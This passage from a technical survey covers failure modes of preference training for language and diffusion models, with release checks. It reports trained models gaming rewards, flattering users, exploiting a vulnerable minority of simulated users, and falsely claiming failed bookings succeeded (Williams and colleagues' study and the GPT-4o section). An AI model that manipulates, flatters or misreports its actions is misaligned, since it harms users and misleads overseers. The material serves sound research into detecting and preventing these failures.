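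*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its internal state, a long list of numbers, with another such list for each token. When each answer is a single token, DPO moves the state towards the chosen token's list and away from the rejected token's.

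To simplify, suppose each list has just one number: −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 2 for Never. The model starts at 85% No, 10% Never and 5% Yes, and in the data, No is preferred to Never. No minus Never is −1, so training moves the state in the negative direction, which is also the direction of Yes. A move of 3 makes No about 170 times as likely as Never, up from 8.5 times, but it also raises Yes to 96% and lowers No to 4%.

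Something similar happened when Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on one prompt to prefer No to Never. The probability of No fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and Yes was among the tokens that became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely.

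DPO training meant to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer, even though the models had written the training responses themselves. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Training on better data raised the refusal rates. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal states were for the two responses, which takes one forward pass over the dataset, then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Pairs of two refusals, or of two harmful answers, tended to score high, so a team that hasn't computed the scores could drop those pairs instead. Dropping them also made DPO safer in Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiments.

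The analysis by Razin and colleagues covers DPO and other losses that depend on the gap between two log-probabilities, but they did not test KTO or ORPO. In KTO, the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable responses can also drop together when the learning rate is too high. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds that when GRPO, a member of the PPO family, trains a model to use tools, correct responses can lose probability if the incorrect ones are similar to them and have low probability. In those runs the reward eventually declined too.

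Plotting the average log-probability of the chosen responses separately from that of the rejected ones shows whether the chosen responses are becoming less likely. Held-out pairs are suitable for this, because *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on test data. The plot should cover the whole run, because the decline can start late. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models that handle both images and text, the chosen responses' implied reward rose briefly under DPO before a long decline.

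A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is a reason to read samples, but it doesn't prove damage. Im and colleagues looked at individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO and found that most log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, while the lowest in each response was typically around −10, meaning that token had become about 20,000 times less likely. These few tokens accounted for much of the fall, which may be why DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen ones less probable. A fall is more worrying in mathematics because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, few responses to a problem are correct, so lost probability can easily go to wrong ones.

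### Whether an SFT term prevents it

ORPO and PRO both include an SFT term that pushes up the probability of the chosen response. The protection this gives depends on the term's weight relative to the preference term. For responses A and B from the worked example, the table compares how strongly the gradient pushes up the chosen response's average log-probability per token with how strongly it pushes down the rejected response's.

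| Loss | Push up on A | Push down on B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO's preference term alone | 1.09 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| PRO on a pair | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| ORPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.09 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| ORPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.54 | 0.66 | 2.3 |
| ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.11 | 0.13 | 8.4 |

When Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost probability at $\lambda=1$ and gained it at 0.5 and 0.1, so an SFT term doesn't always prevent displacement. On pairs, PRO's SFT term is even weaker relative to its preference term and probably does little to prevent it. Its weight is much larger on longer lists, so it has more influence there. The two-stage version of ORPO drops the SFT term and has the lowest ratio in the table. These ratios describe one pair at one moment, and $\lambda=1$ didn't lower the probability of chosen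 responses with OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, so displacement has to be measured in each run.

Adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but filtering the data raised refusal rates further. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) proposes a loss with a similar term. Removing that term lowered Gemma3-4B's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, though this was a single run.

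The term can also hurt performance. Gorbatovski and colleagues raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score by more than ten points by removing it from a two-stage run. Adding such a term to DPO makes sense only if the chosen responses are losing probability and the model's answers are getting worse.

Im and colleagues suggest a milder remedy, a penalty that grows as the combined probability of the two responses moves away from its starting value. The penalty is computed from length-normalised probabilities and would favour the second row of the three-response table over the third. With this penalty and a length-normalised DPO term, chosen responses kept roughly their original likelihood on UltraFeedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose by more than 20% in relative terms, and its results on general benchmarks rose by more than 9%.

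### Answers grow longer without improving

Answers can grow longer for two reasons, and length normalisation addresses only the first. DPO and KTO sum log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so a small change per token counts for more in a long one. Suppose the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected one 50, and training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01. The log-ratios rise by 5 and 0.5, a gap of 4.5, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the log-ratios are averaged over tokens instead, both rise by 0.01 and the gap is zero.

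ORPO, PRO and SimPO all average a response's log-probability over its tokens. The best evidence that this helps is Meng and colleagues' test of SimPO, in which removing the averaging nearly halved the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score and led to long, repetitive text.

The second reason is the labels. If annotators or an AI judge tend to choose the longer answer, any of these losses will train the policy to write longer answers. The SFT term in ORPO and PRO directly trains the policy to match the length of the chosen responses. In PPO, the reward model learns this preference and then rewards length in every batch.

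Before training the policy, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, made sure that their reward model's scores correlated only weakly with response length. Average length then changed by no more than 2%, even in a model whose tone changed noticeably. This is encouraging, but they did not also train against a reward model that favoured length, so it doesn't prove that the check kept length stable.

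The figures to log during training are the average response length on a fixed set of prompts and the share of responses that reach the length limit. With PPO, the correlation between reward and length is also useful. A win rate that rises along with length needs checking, either with a length-adjusted score or by comparing only answers of similar length.

Averaging does not prevent other kinds of collapse. In Afanasyev and Iov's tests, SimPO lowered Gemma3-4B's Arena-Hard score from 7.6 after SFT to 0.7, while DPO raised it to 11.8. SimPO is sensitive to its settings, and they used the same ones for all three base models, so tuning might have avoided this drop.

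### Reward rises while quality falls

A policy trained against a reward model can raise its score by finding responses that the reward model overrates.

Han and colleagues at Meta saw this happen with real users. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart emoji, which about one message in a thousand received. Before they used it for training, its average scores for ten earlier chatbots correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave those chatbots' messages hearts. They then trained Llama3-70B on a weighted mixture of this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

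| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the model began repeatedly saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Hearts rose from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, a small gain compared with the loss in helpfulness. The correlation of 0.95 did not predict this, because none of the ten earlier chatbots had been trained against this reward. Han and colleagues used a method that picks the best of four responses, with a KL penalty. PPO has the same weakness because it optimises the same kind of score.

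They recommend trying several weights and keeping one that improves the target without visible gaming. The version with a weight of 0.1 met both conditions, although its helpfulness score also fell slightly. For PPO, a larger $\beta$ or an earlier checkpoint limits the same kind of drift.

Losses without a reward model can over-optimise too, because their implied reward plays the same role. Most datasets contain each comparison only once, and the DPO loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. At $\beta=0.1$, a predicted preference of 99% requires a log-ratio gap of 46, and the loss still falls beyond that point. ORPO's preference term and PRO's ranking term also keep falling as the gap between responses widens. KTO's gradient shrinks on easy examples, which slows the process but doesn't stop it.

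A model may be overfitting if the gap between preferred and rejected answers keeps growing on the training pairs while results on held-out data get worse. Hong and colleagues trained their DPO models for three epochs, and in most cases the held-out loss rose in the third, so they kept an earlier checkpoint. Held-out loss can reveal overfitting to particular pairs, but not a bias that runs through the whole dataset. To detect that, a team needs people, or a judge not used in training, to compare answers from several checkpoints. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with a different measure of distance. The resulting loss was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks and much more robust to over-optimisation.

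### Answers to one prompt become alike

Preference training concentrates probability on the responses with the highest reward, especially at a low $\beta$, so the objective itself causes some loss of variety. This is fine when only one answer is right, but a problem when a user wants ten ideas for a story.

Hong and colleagues' similarity test of ORPO and DPO also covered answers to different prompts. A cosine similarity of 1 means identical in meaning.

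| Model | Answers to the same prompt | Answers to different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2, DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

A model trained with ORPO gives more similar answers to the same prompt than one trained with DPO, but less similar answers to different prompts. The second result is evidence against the worst kind of collapse, in which a model gives much the same reply to everything.

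Neither comparison is a fair test of the two losses. The Llama-2 DPO run had probably failed, and the Phi-2 DPO model won only 0.8% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 6.4% for ORPO. Poor answers may account for some of the variety in DPO's output. The table also has no figures for the models before preference training, so it doesn't show how much variety either method removed.

PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO and PRO can all reduce the variety of a model's responses. In PPO and GRPO, less variety also slows learning, because when the policy keeps producing the same response, there is nothing to compare it with. A team can easily track variety by measuring how similar five responses to each prompt are and comparing the result with the starting model's. For PPO, DPO and KTO, the obvious remedy is a larger $\beta$. ORPO and PRO have no KL penalty, so a team would have to try a lower learning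 rate or fewer passes through the data. Hong and colleagues, who introduced ORPO, did not test a remedy.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

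OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no results for the update without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much that signal contributed.

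The tests that decide a release missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, as you would expect with a model that is too eager to please. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

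### Training on simulated users

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown a more serious version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO over several rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. They labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations desirable and the bottom sixteenth undesirable, then trained the model on these examples for one epoch before the next round.

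The conversations covered therapy-style chats, travel and event bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged users who wanted to drink or steal, and told users a booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error. Training on simulated feedback also increased harmful behaviour in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

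In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users sensible and left a minority who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Unlike ordinary label noise, which tends to average out, the vulnerable users' ratings were consistent, and the prompt identified those users. Selecting only extreme ratings may have increased these users' influence. If the top sixteenth was drawn from all users' ratings together, the vulnerable 2% could have supplied up to a third of the desirable examples. A real product has a similar imbalance when few users rate anything.

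The team tried two remedies:

- They mixed in safety data from HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, up to 75% of each round's training data. This barely reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests and so made the problem harder to see.
- They had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training, in several variants. This often helped, but no variant worked everywhere. In the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of making them.

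Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests often did not change even for the most harmful models, and did not change at all for the model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable.

The simulation was unrealistic in places. The booking system always failed, for example, and users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience. The study shows that a model trained with KTO can learn to find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real product.

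### Whether another loss would have helped

Switching from KTO to another method probably wouldn't fix problems caused by the feedback. Williams and colleagues got similar results with plain SFT on the best-rated conversations, though training was slower and less reliable than with KTO. They attribute the results to the feedback and expect similar ones from any method that optimises it well.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They study prompts in which the user states a false belief. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with the user has a reward $\Delta$ higher than every response that corrects them. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the optimal policy agrees with probability $p'$, where

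$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time and annotators prefer agreement in 62% of comparisons, which gives a $\Delta$ of 0.5. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy agrees 54% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 amplifies the annotators' mild bias so much that the optimal policy agrees 98% of the time.

PPO approximates this optimal policy and DPO targets the same one, so switching between them would not remove the bias. KTO would be no safer, because it keeps moving towards whatever the majority prefers. ORPO and PRO would train the policy to imitate the agreeable answer. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for picking the best of several responses, which involves no training.

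The choice of pipeline matters a little more than the choice of loss. PPO and its relatives can combine users' ratings with other rewards, and Han and colleagues kept reward gaming under control by giving the ratings a low weight. But OpenAI also combined several rewards and weighted them badly.

The more direct remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the example, the penalty would be 0.5, which cancels the annotators' bias. To apply the penalty, a developer must be able to tell when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it.

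### Checks before release

- For likelihood displacement, compare the log-probability of chosen responses on held-out pairs with the starting model's. If it has fallen, read new answers to those prompts and measure the refusal rate on unsafe requests.
- For length bias, compare answer lengths with the starting model's on the same prompts, and recalculate the win rate using only answers of similar length.
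- For reward over-optimisation, have people or an independent judge compare the final model with earlier checkpoints. List the phrases whose frequency has risen most, since a count of "bye" would have exposed the problem at Meta.
- For loss of diversity, sample five answers to each of a few hundred prompts and measure similarity within and between prompts, before and after training.
- For sycophancy, ask factual questions with and without a false belief stated by the user, and count how often the answer changes. Give testers who think the model feels wrong the power to delay the release.
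- For manipulation of vulnerable users, take prompts like those used in training, change only the description of the user, and compare the replies. Random sampling is a poor substitute, because 100 conversations would include nobody from a 2% minority about 13% of the time.

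## Using the methods on image and other non-text generators

PPO, ORPO, KTO and PRO all use the probability that a model assigns to an output. For a language model, this can be computed directly by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens. Most image generators are diffusion models, which don't provide this probability for a finished image, so none of the four methods works on them unchanged.

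### Why an image has no simple probability

To train a diffusion model, a developer mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where a higher step number $t$ means more noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the prompt $c$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over about 50 steps.

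A diffusion model can reach the same picture through many different sequences of half-finished images, and the picture's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, identify this sum as the main difficulty in moving DPO to images. One way round it is to use the probability of each step, which is exact because the usual samplers draw the next image from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. Another is to approximate the finished image's probability from the network's error in predicting noise.

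### Denoising steps as actions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, took the first route with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward arrives only after the last step, as it does after the last token in text. PPO's probability ratio becomes

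$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The clipping works as before, but the team needed a clip range of 0.0001, compared with the usual 0.2 for text. They used no KL penalty, and instead of using a critic, they normalised new rewards with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt.

The DDPO experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the base model and generated 256 images per round. The rewards included file size after compression and the score from an aesthetics model trained on 176,000 human ratings. After 20,000 scored images, the average aesthetic score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63 on a scale of 1 to 10. DDPO earned more reward than repeatedly retraining the model on its own best images.

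*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) applies the same idea to robots whose movements come from a diffusion model. It nests the denoising steps inside the robot's sequence of movements and runs PPO on both levels. Fine-tuning only the last few denoising steps is often enough.

### Denoising error in place of the log-ratio

DDPO needs fresh images throughout training. Diffusion-DPO, from November 2023, showed how to learn from a fixed dataset instead, and most later losses build on it. It assumes that if a model gives an image a higher probability, it also predicts the noise in that image more accurately. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, write the substitute for the log-ratio as

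$$s(x_0)=\omega_t\Big(\big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2-\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2\Big)$$

The first term is the reference model's squared error and the second is the policy's, so $s$ is positive when the policy denoises the image better than the reference model does. The weight $\omega_t$ is often a constant. Putting $s$ into the DPO loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x^w)-s(x^l)\,]\big)$$

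Suppose the reference model's error is 0.1200 on both images in a pair, and training has lowered the policy's error to 0.1198 on the chosen image and raised it to 0.1201 on the rejected one. With $\omega_t=1$, the gap is 0.0003. At $\beta=2{,}500$, a common setting for this loss, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.75)=0.387$. At $\beta=0.1$, the usual value for text, it would hardly differ from its starting value of 0.693.

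The formula is approximate because the average denoising error gives only a bound on an image's log-probability, and the bound may be tighter for one model than for the other. Training adds a second approximation by measuring $s$ at one random step with one draw of noise instead of averaging over steps and noise, so the same pair can give quite different losses each time it is sampled.

### Learning from likes and dislikes

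Li and colleagues' Diffusion-KTO applies KTO's value function to individual denoising steps. As in KTO for text, the reference point comes from mismatched examples in the batch.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of users' choices between two images made from the same prompt. Images that had won at least one comparison counted as liked (237,530), and the rest counted as disliked (690,538). Ethayarajh and colleagues called this same conversion from pairs naive, and using it meant that the main experiments didn't test the real likes and dislikes that motivate the method. They drew 80% of training examples from the liked images, a liked-to-disliked ratio of four to one, which is well above the range of 1 to 1.5 recommended for text.

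In a study that collected 300 judgements in total, human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to the base model's 75% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time. Automatic scores varied more. ImageReward, a model of human preferences, scored Diffusion-KTO's images higher than Diffusion-DPO's in 78.4% of comparisons, while HPS v2, another such model, did so in only 51.6%.

The team also compared value functions on a toy problem with two-dimensional data. A function like DPO's pushed samples so far from the disliked region that they missed the liked one too. With KTO's S-shaped function, samples avoided the disliked region and stayed in the liked one.

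*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) uses Diffusion-KTO for a robot that handles deformable objects, and notes that a batch can contain only good or only bad examples.

### Dropping the reference model

All three of ORPO's authors also worked on MaPO (margin-aware preference optimization), which Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) present in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*. Like ORPO, it adds a preference term to an imitation term. With $d(x)$ as the policy's average denoising error on an image, the loss is

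$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPO}}=d(x^w)-\beta\log\sigma\big(T\,[\,\phi(x^w)-\phi(x^l)\,]\big),\qquad \phi(x)=\frac{d(x)}{e^{d(x)}-1}$$

where $T$ is the number of denoising steps. If $e^{-d}$ plays the part of ORPO's $P$, then $\phi$ is the odds multiplied by $d$. For small errors $\phi$ is close to $1-d/2$, so the preference term simply rewards a lower error on the chosen image than on the rejected one.

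MaPO is meant to address a problem the team calls reference mismatch. Suppose people prefer cartoons, but the starting model mostly makes realistic pictures. Diffusion-DPO can reach a low loss by making cartoons more likely than they were, even if realistic pictures remain more likely. The same thing happened in the worked example for text. To test this, the team trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model, on sets of 1,000 pairs in which the chosen images had a particular style or the rejected ones were sexual. With GPT-4o as the judge, MaPO's results beat those of Diffusion-DPO and SFT at least 73% of the time. The team built these datasets to show the weakness of a reference model, so the results are weaker evidence of how the methods compare on ordinary preferences.

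On a million ordinary pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, MaPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics (6.17 against 6.03), about the same on HPS v2.1 (31.2 against 31.1) and lower on PickScore (22.5 against 22.7). It took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less memory, excluding the memory for the model itself. Each GPU could hold a batch of 16 instead of 4.

### Several images per prompt

*Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) introduces RankDPO, which is close to LiPO-λ but uses denoising errors in place of log-ratios. To weight pairs, RankDPO uses each image's position in the labelled ranking, whereas LiPO-λ uses each response's position in the policy's current ranking.

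For data, the team had four models make an image for each of 58,000 prompts, and ranked the images by the combined votes of five reward models. Trained on these rankings, SDXL rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and numbers. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 0.70 to 0.74. A second test, with long prompts, shows where SDXL's gain came from:

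| Training of SDXL | Prompt-following score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.65 |
| DPO on the new images, with random labels | 75.66 |
| SFT on the winning new images | 76.56 |
| DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 | 76.74 |
| DPO on the new images | 78.84 |
| RankDPO on the new images | 79.26 |

Changing the data raised DPO's score by 2.1 points, and adding the ranking loss raised it by another 0.4. As with text, the ranking contributed little.

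Diffusion LAIR, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. It converts the rewards for a prompt's images into shares that add up to 1, then subtracts the average share to get a weight $w_i$ for each image. For $N$ images, it minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i\,s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has its minimum at finite values of $s$, given by $s_i=Nw_i/(2\lambda)$. If three images have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at a temperature of 1 are 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. With $\lambda=1$, the targets for $s$ are then 0.50, −0.13 and −0.36.

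Most of the benefit came from knowing which image was best. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with only the winner marked gave an ImageReward score of 0.780, compared with 0.811 for training with the full rewards. Training with the ranks but not the reward sizes gave 0.579.

A shop may know only which images did well and which did badly. For this case, *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) uses a Plackett–Luce loss for product images that favours ranking every good image above every bad one.

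### The offline losses on the same tests

Wang and colleagues also scored the publicly released versions of several earlier models. The table gives their results on one set of prompts. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Base model | Method | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 21.24 | 0.274 | 5.36 | 0.332 | 0.17 |
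| | Diffusion-DPO | 21.50 | 0.277 | 5.45 | 0.337 | 0.35 |
| | Diffusion-KTO | 21.55 | 0.283 | 5.57 | 0.339 | 0.59 |
| | Diffusion LAIR | 21.99 | 0.286 | 5.67 | 0.349 | 0.81 |
| SDXL | None | 22.43 | 0.284 | 5.81 | 0.356 | 0.78 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.69 | 0.289 | 5.82 | 0.365 | 1.07 |
| | MaPO | 22.40 | 0.286 | 5.96 | 0.354 | 0.87 |
| | Diffusion LAIR | 22.77 | 0.292 | 5.85 | 0.366 | 1.10 |

Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO on all five measures, on both sets of prompts. This is better than expected from the text results, where losses that score responses one at a time did worse than pairwise losses. But the released models come from different teams that used different settings, so the loss may not be the reason for Diffusion-KTO's advantage.

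MaPO makes images more attractive but doesn't make them follow the prompt more closely. Karthik and colleagues found the same with long prompts, where MaPO raised SDXL's visual quality score from 0.72 to 0.80 but left its prompt-following score almost unchanged, at 74.5.

Diffusion LAIR leads partly because it trained on PickScore's ratings, while Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO used people's choices. Its GenEval score is better evidence because that test doesn't use a preference model. LAIR raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score from 42.4 to 51.4, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 43.3.

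### GRPO for diffusion and flow models

By 2025, GRPO was also being used for image generation. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) uses two methods, DDPO and GRPO, to train diffusion models. Switching from DDPO to GRPO is a small change because DDPO already normalises rewards by prompt and has no critic. In GRPO, the group is a set of images generated together for one prompt, and every denoising step of an image has the same advantage, as every token of a response does in text.

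Flow-GRPO, from May 2025, extended this to flow models, which also turn noise into an image gradually. Their usual sampler follows a fixed path once the starting noise is chosen, so there are no step probabilities from which to calculate PPO's ratio. Flow-GRPO therefore adds some randomness to each step during training.

Wang and colleagues say that such online methods achieve strong gains in reward but are expensive, hard to run in parallel and prone to reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), memory limits meant that a DDPO baseline could compute gradients for at most two denoising steps per image.

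### KTO for diffusion language models

Some language models now use diffusion too. LLaDA, which has eight billion parameters, starts with a response made entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. The probability of the whole response is again impractical to compute exactly.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapt KTO by estimating a response's log-probability. They mask $l$ of the response's $L$ tokens at random, add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens in those places, and multiply the sum by $L/l$. On average, this gives a lower bound on the response's log-probability.

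A single estimate can be far from the average. Masking one token of a ten-token response gives an estimate of −1 if that token's log-probability is −0.1, while masking a different token with a log-probability of −2 gives −20. Averaging only partly fixes this, because KTO's value function is curved, so noisy inputs shift its average output as well as making it vary. Jindal and colleagues prove that both effects shrink as the estimates become less noisy, so they average four or eight estimates per response and use the same random masks for the policy and the reference model.

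They also replaced KTO's reference point with the batch's average estimated log-ratio, which needs no extra passes through the model. In three tests, this raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points over using no reference point.

The method, ELBO-KTO, won 65.9% of comparisons with the original LLaDA after training on about 13,500 single labelled responses, and 62.3% after training on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o mini judged the comparisons. LLaDA 1.5, trained with a DPO-style loss on about 350,000 pairs, won 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts. This favours ELBO-KTO because its training data came from the same sources as the test prompts. Training on UltraFeedback also raised the GSM8K score from 79.5% to 82.8%.

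Jindal and colleagues count half as many passes per example as for pairwise training, but only because each example has one response instead of two. Most of the computation comes from the repeated estimates, since eight of them take about 64 units per response by the earlier count, compared with 8 for ordinary KTO with a fixed reference point.

### What changes in cost and data

The gap in compute between online and offline training is much wider for images than for text. Diffusion-DPO trains on an image at one random denoising step, which takes 8 units of compute. DDPO runs the network twice at each of 50 steps, because the standard way of making images follow a prompt combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. Generating the image takes 200 units and training on it takes 600, for a total of 100 times as much as Diffusion-DPO. For text, PPO with one epoch takes about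 three times as much compute as DPO. The effective gap for images is less than 100 times, because the model learns less from one random step than from all 50, but it is still large. An A100 GPU takes about 4 seconds to make one image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, so generating the 50,000 images in a typical DDPO run would take about 56 GPU-hours before any training.

Human labels are cheaper for images than for text, because people can judge a picture at a glance. Karthik and colleagues estimate that Pick-a-Pic v2 cost nearly $50,000 for 850,000 pairs, or about 6 cents each, a tenth of the estimate for text. Their own synthetic dataset was far cheaper. They say it cost about $200, though the ten days it took on an A100 would cost $720 at $3 an hour.

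Image datasets also go out of date quickly. Pick-a-Pic v2 contains images 512 pixels wide, while newer models make images 1,024 pixels wide. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on the dataset's winning images, all three quality scores fell slightly. SFT on the winning images from Karthik and colleagues' newer set did improve the same model. A loss with an imitation term, such as MaPO's, therefore needs images at least as good as those the model already makes.

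Diffusion-KTO is attractive mainly because it can learn from likes and dislikes, which are plentiful online, but these reflect the tastes of the people who gave them. Li and colleagues warn that Pick-a-Pic's users may have skewed its preferences towards inappropriate images, so they took the prompts for their human study from another dataset.

Image reward models are easy to fool. When Black and colleagues rewarded large file sizes, the model produced pure noise. When they asked for a certain number of animals and used a vision-language model to check the count, the policy learned to write something like the number on the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. An aesthetics score can favour a particular style even when the model isn't exploiting it. Most of the images its human raters liked best were artworks, and training on it turned photographs into drawings. The team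 dealt with over-optimisation by picking the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate, which requires someone to look at them.

Combining reward models helps somewhat. In Karthik and colleagues' tests, DPO scored 78.8 on prompt following when trained on labels from five reward models and 78.0 with labels from one, though visual quality fell from 0.83 to 0.81. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are also used in most evaluations, so a team that trains on their labels should keep at least one out of training and have people judge some of the images.
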